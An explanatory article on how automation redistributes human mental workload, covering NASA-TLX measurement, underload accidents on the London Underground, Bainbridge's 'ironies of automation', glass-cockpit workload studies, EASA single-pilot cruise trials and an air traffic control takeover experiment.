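# Task allocation and mental workload: when automation moves work instead of removing it

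## What mental workload is and how work is divided between people and machines

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that their work takes up at a given time. Task allocation, called "function allocation" in older engineering texts, is deciding which tasks a person does and which a machine does. It affects mental workload because a machine that takes over part of a job usually changes the rest of the job too. Someone has to watch the machine, judge its output, deal with the items it cannot finish and step in when it fails. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, took up mental workload in the 1970s and 1980s, when the most pressing concern was pilots flying increasingly automated aircraft. The same problem now arises in control rooms, hospitals and offices.

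The fraction of a job that a machine does is therefore a poor guide to how much easier the job becomes. That depends on what work the automation removes, what work it adds, who has to do the added work, and when they have to do it.

### Workload and the number of tasks

One person can be at their limit with one task while another is comfortable with five. Difficulty explains part of this, and so does how much the tasks interfere with each other. The psychologist Christopher Wickens proposed that people have several pools of attention, such as one for seeing and one for hearing, and that two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same pool. In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, a critical review of workload research, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) give the example of a driver who needs directions. Listening to directions while driving is easier than reading them, because reading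 and driving both occupy the eyes.

Workload also changes from minute to minute. The same review cites the researchers Xie and Salvendy, who distinguish the load at one instant, the peak, the average over a task, and the accumulated load, which is the area under the curve of load over time. Two shifts can have the same accumulated load even if one includes ten minutes that nobody could manage. Automation can lower the accumulated load while raising the peak, and a single figure for the day would then show only the improvement.

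Specialists do not agree on a definition of mental workload. Babaei and colleagues report that Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022) found 68 definitions when they surveyed the field in *Human Mental Workload*. Some authors define workload by the demands of the task, some by the effort a person puts in, and a few by the resulting performance. Treating workload as a share of capacity follows older theories in which attention is a limited supply and each task uses a percentage of it. This makes "too much work" easy to understand, but it has the same weakness as those theories: if a person has several pools of attention, a single percentage doesn't show when one is at its limit and the others are nearly idle.

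### How researchers measure it

The usual measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate a task they have just done. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, by Hart and Staveland, describes the NASA research programme behind it, which collected ratings of ten workload-related factors from 16 experiments, ranging from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulation. The final questionnaire has six scales, on which people rate how much thinking and perceiving the task required (mental demand), how much physical activity it required (physical demand), how much time pressure they felt (temporal demand), how well they think they did (performance), how hard they had to work (effort), and how insecure, irritated or stressed they felt (frustration).

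Each scale is a line with 20 equal intervals, which gives a rating from 0 to 100. In the original procedure, which NASA set out in a manual, the person also goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the member of each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a scale wins is its weight, from 0 to 5, and the weights add up to 15. The overall score is then

overall workload = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

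where each r is a rating and each w its weight. A scale that wins all five of its comparisons supplies a third of the total weight, and a scale that wins none drops out. Many researchers now skip the weights and average the six ratings. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, a survey of 550 studies by one of the questionnaire's two developers, found 29 that compared the versions. The simple average proved more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, "so it seems you can take your pick".

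The questionnaire is easy to use and responds to changes in a task, but its scores are harder to interpret. Ratings depend on what the person was doing just before and on the range of tasks they have met in the experiment. There is no agreed "redline", a score above which workload is too high, and Hart thought in 2006 that the field was a long way from one. The relation between load and rating seems to follow an S-shaped curve, so a score of 80 doesn't mean a third more workload than a score of 60. People can also score above zero when they have nothing to do. Babaei and colleagues mention two groups of participants who only had to wait and still scored 12.0 and 14.8. A rating given at the end of a task also combines its peak, average and total workload in proportions that nobody has worked out, which is a problem because concerns about automation are mostly about peaks.

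A second method measures spare capacity. While someone does the main job, the researcher adds a small extra task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on, and times the responses. Slower responses suggest that the main job is leaving less capacity free. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, point out that this can pick up a change even while performance on the main job holds steady and a supervisor would see nothing wrong. But the method relies on both tasks drawing on a common supply of attention. If the extra task uses hearing and the main job uses vision, responses may stay quick while the visual work is close to its limit. The extra task also adds work, which may be unacceptable in a real control room.

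Researchers can also estimate workload from heart and brain signals, which require neither a questionnaire nor an extra task and can be recorded continuously with a sensor. A steadier interval between heartbeats and stronger fast (beta) brain waves usually count as signs of high workload, but these signals are not dependable across jobs. Matthews and colleagues report that in simulations of nuclear plant control and of unmanned vehicles, harder conditions always raised people's workload ratings, but the bodily pattern differed between jobs, and in some cases the heart and brain signals moved in the opposite direction to what was expected. *Measuring mental workload using physiological measures* (Charles and Nixon, 2019) reviewed six such measures and concluded that no single one clearly distinguishes levels of mental workload.

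The methods often disagree, so combining them works less well than it would if they all measured one quantity. One study found that ratings and readings from five physiological sensors were largely independent of one another. Ratings don't reliably match performance either. Matthews and colleagues collected results for ten measures of performance on demanding tasks, and people who reported a higher overall workload did significantly worse on only four. They suggest either treating each workload measure as a practical predictor of a particular outcome or giving up the idea of a single underlying workload. The first seems enough for judging automation. If NASA-TLX scores fall after a machine is introduced, people found the job less demanding, but the scores don't show whether they have capacity left for an emergency.

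### Too much and too little

Overload, the simpler case, occurs when work demands more than the person can give, so they drop tasks, slow down or make mistakes. Early workload research dealt mainly with overload because errors in a cockpit are so dangerous, and the design advice that followed was to make workload as low as possible.

That advice was wrong for people who must stay ready to act. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Automation and mental workload*, a briefing by the British rail accident inspector Mark Young, explains that in underload, when demands stay very low, a person's attention degrades and their capacity to deal with anything unusual shrinks. This becomes a problem only when demand suddenly rises, because the person then has less capacity to meet it than they would have had in the middle of a busy shift.

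Young gives two cases from the London Underground, both on trains that drove themselves between stations while an operator in the cab worked the doors, watched the passengers and started the train. On 31 January 2018, a train's closing doors trapped a passenger at Notting Hill Gate. The operator started the train without noticing her, and it dragged her along the platform and about 15 metres into the tunnel, seriously injuring her. Seven months later, another train left Finchley Road with ten doorways open and about 30 passengers on board, and it reached 62 km/h on the way to the next station. A door fault had occurred after a long undemanding spell, and the operator, unaware that the doors were open, bypassed the interlock so that the train could leave. Nobody measured either operator's workload. Investigators inferred underload from the repetitive job and the kind of mistake, so the cases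 are consistent with the theory but don't prove it. In the second case, investigators also faulted training that had not prepared operators for sudden faults under time pressure.

Textbooks draw the relationship between workload and performance as an upside-down U, with the best performance at a moderate workload. This is a fair first approximation, but Babaei and colleagues give reasons to treat it with care. Failing at a task can make it feel more demanding, so a high workload rating may be the result of poor performance rather than its cause. People also adapt by working harder for a while or lowering their goals. Performance then stays level, and the curve does not show the extra effort or the lowered goals.

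Hart notes that people can rate watching for rare events as extremely high in workload, even though it looks undemanding. Responding to the events takes little work, but staying attentive for them takes a lot of effort. A night-shift operator monitoring machines can therefore be understimulated and exhausted at the same time, and a manager who counts interventions would see neither problem.

### Ways of dividing the work

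The classic guide to task allocation dates from 1951, when the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control for the National Research Council. The report listed what people do better and what machines do better, so that designers could give each task to whichever did it better. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a review by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reproduces the list, which runs roughly as follows.

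| People do better | Machines do better |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint sights and sounds | Responding quickly to control signals; applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light and sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Keeping a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part when needed | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
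| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgment | |

Much of the left-hand column is out of date. Dickerson and colleagues observe that machines now rival or exceed people at some tasks that once seemed uniquely human. If that were the only problem, a designer could keep the method and update the entries.

The more serious objection is to the method's assumption that a machine can replace a person in a task and leave everything around it unchanged. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, call this the substitution principle and argue that it works only when the parts do not interact and do not wear. People and machines at work interact constantly. A list of who is better at what leaves out how automation changes the person's work. When software takes over a calculation, for example, the person who used to do it loses the running sense of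 the figures that came with doing it, and now has to notice when the software is wrong.

In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) gave 12 pilots in a flight simulator three jobs: following a flight path, correcting lights and gauges that strayed from normal, and finding ground targets and firing the right weapon. Only targeting was ever automated. In one condition the computer did all of it, and in another it found and identified the target but left the pilot to fire. Hancock expected the pilots to do best on the other two jobs when targeting was fully automated, since they then had the least to do. Both forms of automation reduced flight-path errors, but pilots responded to the lights and gauges faster under partial automation than under full automation. Hancock had told the pilots to keep watching the automatic system, and they knew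 they would have to answer a question about its accuracy, so they had to monitor a task they no longer performed. This is a small piece of evidence, with 12 people and six-minute trials. The experimenter also imposed the monitoring on purpose, though employers do the same whenever they hold a person responsible for what a machine does.

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens described the division more finely by splitting a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. A designer can automate each stage to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic. An air traffic control system might be highly automated in the first two stages, collecting radar data and working out which aircraft are on course to meet, but leave the controller to choose an instruction and give it. Automation of the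 decision stage is usually described using an older ten-point scale by Sheridan and Verplank. At level 5 the machine acts only after a person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless a person objects within a set time.

The degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does from presenting information through deciding to acting, thus has at least two dimensions. Two systems may each do "half the task", but one may leave a person to make the decisions while the other leaves them to monitor the machine's decisions. Dickerson and colleagues found that the literature since 1983 overwhelmingly favours moderate automation, around levels 5 and 6, with machines doing more of the perceiving and people keeping the decisions. Their final set of 123 sources leaned towards qualitative frameworks and excluded research on driving, so this finding is better read as professional consensus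 than as a measured optimum. Experiments with air traffic controllers and drivers test the preference for moderate automation more directly.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of what goes wrong with automation. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied the operators of industrial plants, was writing about factories and power stations where automatic control ran the process and a human operator stood by for abnormal conditions. Each step of her argument depends on the one before.

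The designer regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and tries to remove them by automating whatever can be automated, which tends to be the easy and predictable parts of the work. The operator keeps "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks are an arbitrary collection that nobody chose to fit together or to suit a person, and the designer may have given little thought to helping anyone do them.

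Besides these remaining tasks, operators have a new duty to monitor the automation, which people do badly. Bainbridge cites wartime and post-war vigilance studies which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the automation instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write a log doesn't help much, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. If the company installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, even an attentive operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and may lack the knowledge to do that.

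In a takeover, the operator resumes a task that the machine was doing, which requires skills that fade without use. An unpractised operator trying to move a process to a new level overshoots, corrects, and sets it swinging around the target, where a practised one would get it there smoothly with a few actions. Knowledge also fades, since people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

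The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Operators who ran plants manually would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Human factors researchers now use the term situation awareness for knowing what is happening in a system, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Someone who takes over suddenly has no time to build up this knowledge and has to act on very little information.

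The timing makes this worse, because the machine hands over, or the operator steps in, when something has already gone wrong. An abnormal process needs unusual actions, so the operator ought to be more skilled and less loaded than average, but the preceding steps have left the operator less skilled and more loaded. Clumsy corrections add to the workload, and it is hard to tell whether a strange reading reflects the original fault or the last correction. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person, and she called this perhaps the final irony.

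She recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, automation that fails obviously instead of masking a growing fault, and a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice if that was impossible. She doubted that any of these remedies was complete, since no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of.

Bainbridge's paper reports no experiment of its own. Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, compared her argument with accidents in *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that borrows her title. On one cruise ship, the officers had entered unsuitable settings into an automatic navigation system and then handed the watch to the second mate. He saw the ship turning too sharply, switched the system off and steered by hand, as operators learn to do. His corrections set up a growing swing that tilted the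 ship to 24 degrees and injured 298 of the 4,454 people on board. Bainbridge had described almost exactly this kind of oscillation. In 2010 an oil pipeline burst in Michigan, and control room staff in Canada misread the alarms for more than 17 hours, at times pumping harder, while over 800,000 gallons of oil escaped. They called in supervisors, who also misjudged the situation. Bainbridge had warned that a supervisor who has not been practising is no better placed to take over than the operator.

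Strauch concluded that the problems remained unresolved and added a new one: automation can hide an operator's weaknesses until a situation arises in which it can't help. Accidents chosen with hindsight can show that this chain of events happens, but not how often it happens or how many accidents the same automation prevented. The cruise ship accident also fits the argument less closely than it first appears, since investigators blamed wrong settings in the navigation system and poor training in its use, not faded steering skills.

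Hollnagel and Dekker argue that Bainbridge did not explicitly address the substitution principle, and that her field continued to treat human variability as a defect to remove through training or design. They think imperfectly designed systems keep running because people can depart from the plan. If they are right, a design that permits the operator only a narrow set of responses removes an ability the system will need in an emergency.

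Another, simpler gap is that the argument identifies the kinds of work automation adds but not the amounts. Added monitoring might cancel out a tenth of the work saved or all of it, and only measurement can show which.

### Counting the work removed and the work added

In an invented example, a clerk handles 100 cases in a 600-minute working day. Eighty easy cases take 3.75 minutes each and 20 hard ones take 15 minutes each, so each group takes 300 minutes in total.

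The office buys software that processes the 80 easy cases. The clerk must check each one, which takes 2 minutes, or 160 minutes in all. The software fails on four of them, and each failure takes 20 minutes to correct, or 80 minutes in all. The hard cases still take 300 minutes. The clerk's day is now 300 + 160 + 80 = 540 minutes, so automating 80% of the cases has removed 10% of the work.

The general form is a subtraction:

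net work removed = work removed − checking − coordination − recovery

Checking is judging and correcting the machine's output. Recovery is the larger effort of dealing with the machine's failures and with exceptions, which are items it cannot finish and passes to a person. Coordination is everything people do only because the work is split, including setting up the machine, giving it information, and finding out what it has done. Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck*, a Georgia Institute of Technology report for NASA, similarly separates "taskwork" from the "teamwork" that arises when a pilot and automation share a job.

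The clerk's coordination time was zero, so the saving per automated case is 3.75 − 2 − (0.05 × 20) = 0.75 minutes, or 45 seconds, where 0.05 is the failure rate of four in 80. The saving would disappear if the clerk spent 45 seconds on each case opening the software and copying in a reference number, or if the software failed seven times a day instead of four. An office that looked only at accuracy would see the extra failures as a drop from 95% to just over 91% and might not be concerned.

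The example assumes that a failure takes the clerk 20 minutes to handle, more than five times as long as the same easy case took by hand. This assumption rests on reasons Bainbridge gave. The clerk has not been following the case, has to reconstruct what the software did, and may have lost the habit of doing such cases.

A computer's help can also make performance worse, as in a study by Ephrath that Bainbridge mentions, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. She also reports that Ephrath and Young found people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. Help seems most useful when there is a lot of work to take away, and Chu and Rouse had already tried a rule that brought in the computer only when tasks were queuing.

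An office can easily make the software appear to save more time by checking less of its output. Suppose the clerk checks only half of the automated cases, picked at random, and so finds two of the four failures. Checking falls to 80 minutes and recovery to 40, which shortens the day to 420 minutes. The other two failures go out undetected. A customer or a colleague in the complaints department will spend time on them later, but nobody counts that time when estimating what the software saved. An accurate estimate must include the time of everyone who receives some of the work.

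Mental workload also depends on more than the number of minutes worked. Before the software arrived, the clerk spent half the day on easy cases, which gave some rest between the hard ones. Now hard cases and failures fill 380 of the 540 minutes, about 70%, and most of the remaining time goes to checking output that is right 19 times out of 20, which is close to the kind of monitoring people do badly. The day is shorter but may well be more tiring. The clerk is now busy for 90% of the available time instead of all of it, but only on average. If the four failures arrive within the same hour, the clerk has 80 minutes of work to do in that hour, on top of any hard case already open.

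## Airliner cockpits: less work in cruise, more in descent

Airliners gave researchers an early chance to see how automation affects workload in a real job. During the 1980s airlines began flying aircraft with "glass cockpits", which Flight Safety Foundation (1989) defined as flight decks with mainly cathode-ray screens instead of electromechanical instruments. Many pilots switched from the older cockpits to the new ones, and some switched back, so they were able to compare the two.

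### What the computers took over

The flight management system affected workload more than the screens did. This computer stores the route, calculates speeds and descent paths, and steers the aircraft through the autopilot. On the Boeing 757 and 767, a crew can program it to guide the aircraft from shortly after take-off until it is rolling along the runway after landing. Pilots of older aircraft did much more of this themselves, working out their position from radio beacons and calculating descents in their heads.

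Manufacturers also used the new equipment to eliminate the flight engineer, the third crew member who looked after the engines, fuel and electrical systems on older wide-body airliners. The change was contentious enough that Boeing also designed a three-crew cockpit for the 767 in case unions or regulators insisted on it, according to FlightGlobal. The two pilots took on what remained of the engineer's job, so some of the work that automation saved did not reduce their own workload.

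In return, pilots had to program the computer, watch what it did and keep track of its modes. A mode is the rule the autopilot is currently following, such as "hold this heading" or "follow the programmed descent". The system can change modes by itself, and a small display called the flight mode annunciator shows which ones are active. Hutchins, Holder and Hayward note in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation* that the diagrams describing the full logic fill dozens of pages, so pilots seem to rely on simplified versions of it. Several pilots they surveyed wrote in the margin that they didn't always check the annunciator, though they knew they should.

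### Wiener's 757 crews and "clumsy automation"

The best-known study of how pilots took to these aircraft is *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989), by Earl Wiener, a human factors researcher at the University of Miami. He spent three years studying 757 crews at two US airlines, asking them about training, errors, workload, their attitudes to automation, and how the 757 compared with aircraft they had flown before. His questionnaire included 36 statements, which pilots rated on a five-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement.

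More than 90% of the pilots thought the new displays were a big step forward, but similar numbers agreed and disagreed that automation had failed to reduce workload. Wiener later summarized his cockpit research in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* and concluded that workload "may be increased or decreased", with less physical work but more planning, choosing between alternatives and monitoring. He also found that crews spent less time looking out of the window in the terminal area, the busy airspace around an airport, and that air traffic control limited their use of the system's best features, especially its automatic management of climbs and descents.

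Wiener called this pattern "clumsy automation", meaning equipment that reduces workload when it is already low and increases it when it is already high. In cruise, the computer flies a route that the crew entered before departure, so the crew has little to do. In descent, air traffic controllers change the plan, and the crew may have to enter each change into the computer.

A controller may assign a different runway to a 757 that is already descending with its arrival programmed. In an older aircraft, the crew would tune the radio to the new runway's beam, talk through the new approach, and fly the headings and altitudes the controller gave them. The 757 crew must do all of that and also reprogram the computer.

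One pilot looks down at a keypad between the seats, finds the page for arrivals, and selects the new runway and the route leading to it. The computer may leave a gap between the old and new routes that the pilot has to close. Altitude and speed limits from the old arrival may have disappeared. Both pilots should check the new route before activating it. The computer then recalculates the descent, and if the new runway is closer, the aircraft may suddenly be too high. The crew has to choose another mode or extend the speed brakes, then check that the autopilot is doing what they intended.

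None of these steps is difficult. But in the 90 seconds a pilot might spend on the keypad, an aircraft at 250 knots travels more than six nautical miles, and if it is descending at 1,800 feet a minute, it loses 2,700 feet. The controller may also call with a new heading or speed. The other pilot has to fly, listen to the radio and look for traffic without the usual cross-check, because the first pilot is typing.

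Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, built on Wiener's idea in their studies of pilots using flight management systems. Woods thought the pattern extended well beyond aviation, and that in operating rooms and space mission control too, the new demands of badly adapted technology tend to fall in the busiest and most critical periods.

### What the measurements found

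Wiener relied largely on pilots' general accounts of their work. Alan Roscoe, a doctor and former chief medical officer of the British airline Britannia Airways, recorded workload during flights. His *Workload in the Glass Cockpit* (1992) compared Britannia's new 767s with its older 737-200s, which already had two-pilot crews. The first phase studied 12 pilots in the 737 and again after they had converted to the 767, and two management pilots switched between the types every six months. Pilots rated their workload on the ten-point Bedford scale, where higher numbers mean more workload. An observer in the cockpit also rated it, and a monitor recorded the pilot's heart rate.

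Over 73 flights, workload was almost always noticeably lower in the 767. Roscoe had concentrated on take-off, initial climb, approach and landing, so the reduction was not limited to cruise. Automatic landings had average workload ratings below 2.5, compared with about 3.5 for approaches and landings flown by hand. Monitoring an automatic landing evidently took pilots less effort than flying the landing themselves.

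Most of these figures came from the pilot flying, and the other pilot did not always benefit. On a departure flown by hand, following guidance on the display, the 767 was easier than the 737 for the pilot flying, but the other pilot had more to do because the guidance system needed frequent new settings. When five 767 first officers rated their own flights over two or three months, their ratings for the two jobs were almost equal, at 3.20 for flying and 3.36 for not flying on departures, and 3.44 for flying and 3.22 for not flying on arrivals.

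Emergencies could tip the balance further. Roscoe's colleagues at Britannia also volunteered for a 767 simulator, where they gave the following overall ratings.

| Situation | Pilot flying | Other pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Normal instrument departure | 2.5–3 | 2.5 |
| Normal approach and landing | 3–3.5 | 2.5–3 |
| Rejected take-off | 4–5.5 | 2.5–3 |
| Engine fire during take-off | 3.5–5.5 | 4–5.5 |

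In a rejected take-off, the pilot at the controls has most of the work. In an engine fire, the autopilot can take over much of the flying while the other pilot works through a long list of actions. Roscoe suggested that a captain might choose to fly during an emergency because flying could leave more time to think. He had data from only seven pilots at that point, and some of the ranges in the table are based on three or four ratings.

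A NASA simulator study, *The impact of cockpit automation on crew coordination and communication* (Kanki, Gregorich, Wiener and colleagues, 1991), was less favourable to the new aircraft. Airline crews flew the same kind of mission in either the traditional DC-9-30 or its glass-cockpit descendant, the MD-88. Differences in performance were generally small, but where there were any, they favoured the DC-9. The DC-9 crews also rated their own workload as lower. The severity of errors did not differ significantly.

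These results don't necessarily conflict. Boeing designed the 767 around its new cockpit, whereas the MD-88 was developed from an older aircraft, so the 767's automation may have been better. The studies also used different methods. Roscoe followed the same pilots from one aircraft type to the other on routine passenger flights. The NASA team compared different crews on a simulated flight like those airlines use for training, which usually include a problem to solve. If clumsy automation mainly hurts when the plan changes, the harm will tend not to show up in a study of routine flights.

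### Why pilots and measurements disagreed

Roscoe blamed part of the disagreement on Wiener's questionnaire. The statement about workload read: "Automation does not reduce total workload since there is more to monitor now." Roscoe thought this was a leading statement, and he seems right, because a pilot might well tick "agree" just because they think there is more to monitor.

He also suspected that experience mattered, and interviewed 37 Britannia pilots who had flown the 767 for a year or more. Thirty-two said that just after converting, they had often found the workload higher than in the 737, especially just before and during departure. After about six months this was unusual. Twelve first officers who went back to the 737 on promotion to captain said their workload was much greater there, and that it fell with time but stayed above what they remembered from the 767.

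A 1998 survey by Hutchins and colleagues provides a useful check on both explanations. They put 15 of Wiener's statements, slightly reworded, to 757 and 767 pilots at another large US airline, and received 562 usable replies, about a fifth of the surveys they sent. On a scale where 3 is neutral and 5 is strong agreement, the statement that automation does not reduce workload scored 2.69. Pilots were again divided, but this time more disagreed with it than agreed. Those with more hours in automated aircraft were less likely to agree, while those with more total flying hours were more likely to.

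So experience seems to help, and the wording did not force people to agree. But inexperience cannot explain all of Wiener's result, because by the second round of his survey the pilots had a median of 1,100 hours on the 757. At the rate the 1998 group reported, that is about two years' flying, well past the six months that Britannia's pilots needed.

I can't confidently attribute the remaining gap to a single cause, but the two methods measured different things. Roscoe's ratings covered particular stretches of flight, mostly from the perspective of the pilot flying. Pilots responding to Wiener's statement judged the whole job, including the programming, the monitoring and the worst descents they could remember. A few bad arrivals could affect that overall judgement while barely changing the average of ratings from individual stretches.

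The evidence therefore supports "more work in descent" only under some conditions. For experienced pilots on routine flights, workload fell in descent as well as in cruise. Workload in descent rises during the first months on a new aircraft, for the pilot who makes the entries, and probably when a late change forces the crew to reprogram.

By contrast, Roscoe's heart-rate records and pilots' reports suggested that pilots were sometimes under-aroused during automatic flight, mostly in cruise and especially at night. On night return flights of similar length, 767 pilots reported less fatigue than 737 pilots, but they were bored, in a quieter cockpit, at an hour when they would normally be asleep. Many had learned to prepare for the descent by going over the flight and thinking about what might go wrong at the destination.

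### Training, rules and better interfaces

Airlines could make the first months easier through training. Wiener considered 757 training good overall but thought it emphasized the automation too much and basic flying too little. He also wanted more training in crew coordination. Two pilots who can each reprogram the aircraft need to agree on who does so and who watches, and it is harder to see what a colleague is doing on a keypad than on a control wheel.

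Some airlines also responded by discouraging crews from reprogramming the flight computer at low altitude, commonly below 10,000 feet. A crew given a late runway change would instead dial the controller's headings and altitudes straight into the autopilot, or fly by hand. This takes seconds and keeps both pilots looking up. But the crew loses the computer's descent path just when a shortened approach makes it most useful, and must calculate the descent themselves. The policy works only if pilots have kept up that skill, and loss of skill was one of Bainbridge's worries about automation in general.

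Designers could also make the change quicker to enter. Chandra (1989), in *An Evaluation of Automation for Flight Path Management in Transport Category Aircraft*, studied this task by asking 767 and 737-300 pilots how they would improve the system and then simulating amended clearances. Wiener's suggestions included displays that make errors obvious, warnings that predict trouble, and systems that infer what the crew is trying to do.

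These remedies had not solved the problem by 1998. Pilots in the later survey were more positive than Wiener's on most points, but they leaned towards agreeing that setting up the automation could take more time than flying by hand, whereas Wiener's pilots had leaned towards disagreeing. Hutchins and colleagues suggested that the difference might come from company policy or from denser air traffic, which required more reprogramming in flight.

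### One pilot at the controls in cruise

An airline may ask why both pilots need to be awake in cruise if they have little to do. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot flies alone during parts of the cruise while the other sleeps. Both would still be at the controls for take-off and landing. The aim is to carry fewer pilots on long-haul flights, which now need extra crew so that pilots can rest. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace research centres to find out whether flying this way could be as safe as keeping two pilots on duty.

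Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"*, had five crews fly an uneventful cruise in an Airbus A320 simulator early in the morning, after a 3 a.m. arrival. Pilots flying alone while their colleagues slept rated their workload lower, and their fatigue and boredom higher, than before or after the solo period. Several of the lone pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Their colleagues slept for an average of 99 minutes when undisturbed.

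For three of the crews, the researchers interrupted the pilot's rest with an airport closure and, three minutes later, an engine fire. These crews completed the measured actions as quickly as crews whose resting pilot had been back on duty for 40 minutes, but they found the fire slightly more work. One of the three woken pilots did not feel fit to help, so the other pilot in that crew dealt with the fire alone and reported greater effort. With so few crews, the equal times are weak evidence that being woken suddenly is harmless.

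A second experiment made the lone pilot's job harder. Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, had nine crews fly two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator. In one, a passenger fell ill, seemed to recover and then needed an urgent landing. In the other, the aircraft lost two hydraulic systems. The resting pilot returned a few minutes after being called, but under the trial procedure could not act or join in decisions until 15 minutes after waking, to allow for grogginess, known as sleep inertia.

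The lone pilots rated mental demand on a NASA-TLX scale, which ran from 0 to 10 in this study. Their median rating was 3.0 in the medical scenario and 7.9 in the hydraulic failure. Individual ratings varied widely, and in the hydraulic failure two pilots gave 10 and two gave 0. Once the second pilot was back on duty, the median fell only to 6.8.

In the medical scenario, the lone pilot had to decide when to wake the other. Four did so after the first or second call from the cabin, and five waited until the doctor wanted an immediate landing. The early callers' median rating for mental demand was 2.5 while alone and 6.5 afterwards; the late callers' was 4.2 and 3.7. These ratings suggest that calling early moved much of the work to a time when two people could share it. One early caller, however, gave a rating of 8.5 while alone, because the crew had chosen to land at an airport very close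 by.

In 11 of the 18 runs, the returning pilot began working or helping with decisions before the 15-minute wait was over. In eight runs, the lone pilot started a diversion without waiting for the captain, and four of those crews later changed the destination. One pilot had headed for Lisbon without noticing that it had closed. The resting pilots spent their time in a briefing room or coffee bar and did not sleep, so an early return might be riskier for real crews.

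The project's *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) identifies three problems as harder than workload: noticing when the lone pilot is ill or asleep, replacing the second pilot's cross-checks, and managing the impairment that can last up to 35 minutes after the other pilot wakes.

An earlier simulator study found that pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation, ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes. No available sensor system matches a person sitting alongside at detecting this. Software could look for odd or missing control inputs, but a pilot in cruise may go a long time without touching anything, so a lack of inputs is weak evidence of incapacitation. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but if a pilot collapsed at a random moment, the average delay would be seven and a half minutes, even if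 the crew member recognised the problem at once. Many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

While one pilot rests, the other must stay strapped in and cannot go to the toilet during a segment that may last two and a half hours. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot has perhaps 15 to 30 seconds to wake, understand what has happened and put on a mask. Even an uneventful rest adds work for both pilots, because it needs a briefing before and after.

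Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is weaker than finding the idea unsafe. The manufacturers had not given them details of some of the systems meant to support a lone pilot, so the researchers could not judge how well those systems would work. EASA has since paused its research on reduced crews, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025), and wants manufacturers to first develop and prove a "smart cockpit" with new ways of relieving workload.

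## Air traffic control and driving experiments: taking over when automation fails

The cockpit studies mostly measured workload while the automation was working. Automation rarely fails in service, but researchers can easily schedule failures in a laboratory to see how well people take over. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) scheduled six failures for each of 204 students in an air traffic control simulation.

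### A conflict that the software misses

Each student managed one sector of airspace, typically with about eight aircraft in it. They accepted aircraft flying in, handed over aircraft flying out, and watched for conflicts, meaning pairs that would come within five nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. To find a conflict, a student had to pick out two aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths and judge how close they would get. Clicking on both aircraft made one climb 1,000 feet. Some pairs were near misses that would stay just far enough apart, and clicking on such a pair set off a false-alarm sound.

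Half of the students used software with a lower degree of automation. It highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, including near misses, and left the student to decide which pairs were conflicts and resolve them. The other half used software with a higher degree of automation. It resolved a conflict automatically as soon as the student accepted the second aircraft, then logged it. Both versions handled 24 of the 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six, two in each half-hour session. When the software missed a conflict, an alert sounded only once the aircraft were already too close.

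Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer, on average, to resolve a missed conflict. An aircraft at 510 knots flies about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the required horizontal separation. The two groups resolved similar proportions of the missed conflicts, so the extra automation delayed takeovers but did not clearly make more of them fail.

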